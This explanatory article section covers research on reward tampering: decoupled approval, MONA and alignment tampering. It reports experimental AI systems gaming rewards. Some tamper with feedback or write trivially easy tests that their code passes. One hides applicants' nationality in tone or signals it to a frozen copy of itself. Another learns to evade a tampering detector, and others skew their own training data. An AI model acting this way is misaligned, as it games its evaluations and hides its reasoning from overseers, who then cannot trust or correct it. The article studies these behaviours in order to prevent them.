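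In the apple-collecting world, the policy-gradient method worked better than Q-learning. With Q-learning, decoupling cut the share of distorted episodes only from 26% to 12%, still twice the rate of an agent with nothing to gain from tampering. Decoupled agents earned more than 80% of the supervisor's own return on all 1,000 small random problems, while agents with ratings of their own actions did so on 35% of them. But in a second 3D task, where the simulated supervisor disapproved of tampering, every agent trained on ratings tampered in at most 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling.

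### Tests on language models

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a related idea to language models. The reward for each step includes an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later, and training maximizes that step's reward alone. The corresponding diagram has no path from an action to later rewards, so training does not reward the model for setting up a better evaluation for itself. The model could still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step.

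In one experiment, a model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that earned reward for passing those tests. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write valid but very easy tests and code that passed them without solving the problem. A model trained with MONA on the same step-by-step rewards earned less measured reward, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests.

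In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then used the rewritten version to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey nationality through tone, for example by describing identical finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The decisions of the model trained with MONA did not depend on nationality.

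The result changed when Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement with an actual outcome. They let a frozen copy of the model finish the task and rated the first step by the copy's score. The model being trained couldn't coordinate with its future self, but it learned to signal the nationality to the frozen copy instead. A separate decision-maker is therefore not enough to prevent steering if the rating still depends on how that decision-maker responds.

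These were two-step tasks, and the researchers had told the programming model to write bad solutions at first so that training could improve it. The loan test is also only weak evidence that models learn to hide things when they are monitored, because in one run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality instead of penalizing them, and the model still left nationality out of its text and signalled it through tone.

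*Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that a model can skew its training data without any false reports. People usually compare answers that the model wrote. If its better answers also share some bias, people will prefer them for their quality, but the comparisons won't show that the bias wasn't the reason. When the researchers deliberately gave models this pattern, the share of biased answers rose from 19% to 100% during training. Existing remedies that reduced the bias also reduced quality. Whether the pattern arises in ordinary training is an open question.

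The models in this experiment did not need to understand that they were in training. In Højmark and colleagues' experiments with planted beliefs, by contrast, a model's behaviour depended on what it had learned about its grader.

### Objections and replies

A supervisor may find it hard to judge an action that never happened, since they have to imagine its consequences. Uesato and colleagues accept this and suggest asking about larger decisions, such as where a robot should go instead of how it should move each joint. They also propose using AI systems to help the supervisor. The amount of feedback is another concern, since their agents trained for about 100 million steps with simulated ratings. The researchers reply that other approval-based methods have learned simple games from less than 15 minutes of human feedback.

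An agent penalized for detected tampering can learn to evade the detector. Uesato and colleagues tested this penalty with a detector that had caught every tampering episode of a separately trained agent. The new agent learned to gradually move the blocks that stored its feedback. It distorted its feedback in 84% of episodes and escaped detection in 46%. Uesato and colleagues still recommend using detectors alongside decoupling, or as a check before release.

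Relying on approval can also make a system less capable. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a winning move at Go that experts at first took for a mistake, and an overseer would probably have rated it badly. Farquhar and colleagues agree that MONA would have difficulty learning such a move. They don't recommend MONA for the systems of their time. They present it as an option when people can trust neither the measured outcomes nor their own ability to spot a harmful plan.

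MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues argue that such tricks are often easier to detect than plans spread over several steps, and they advise designers to make each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately.
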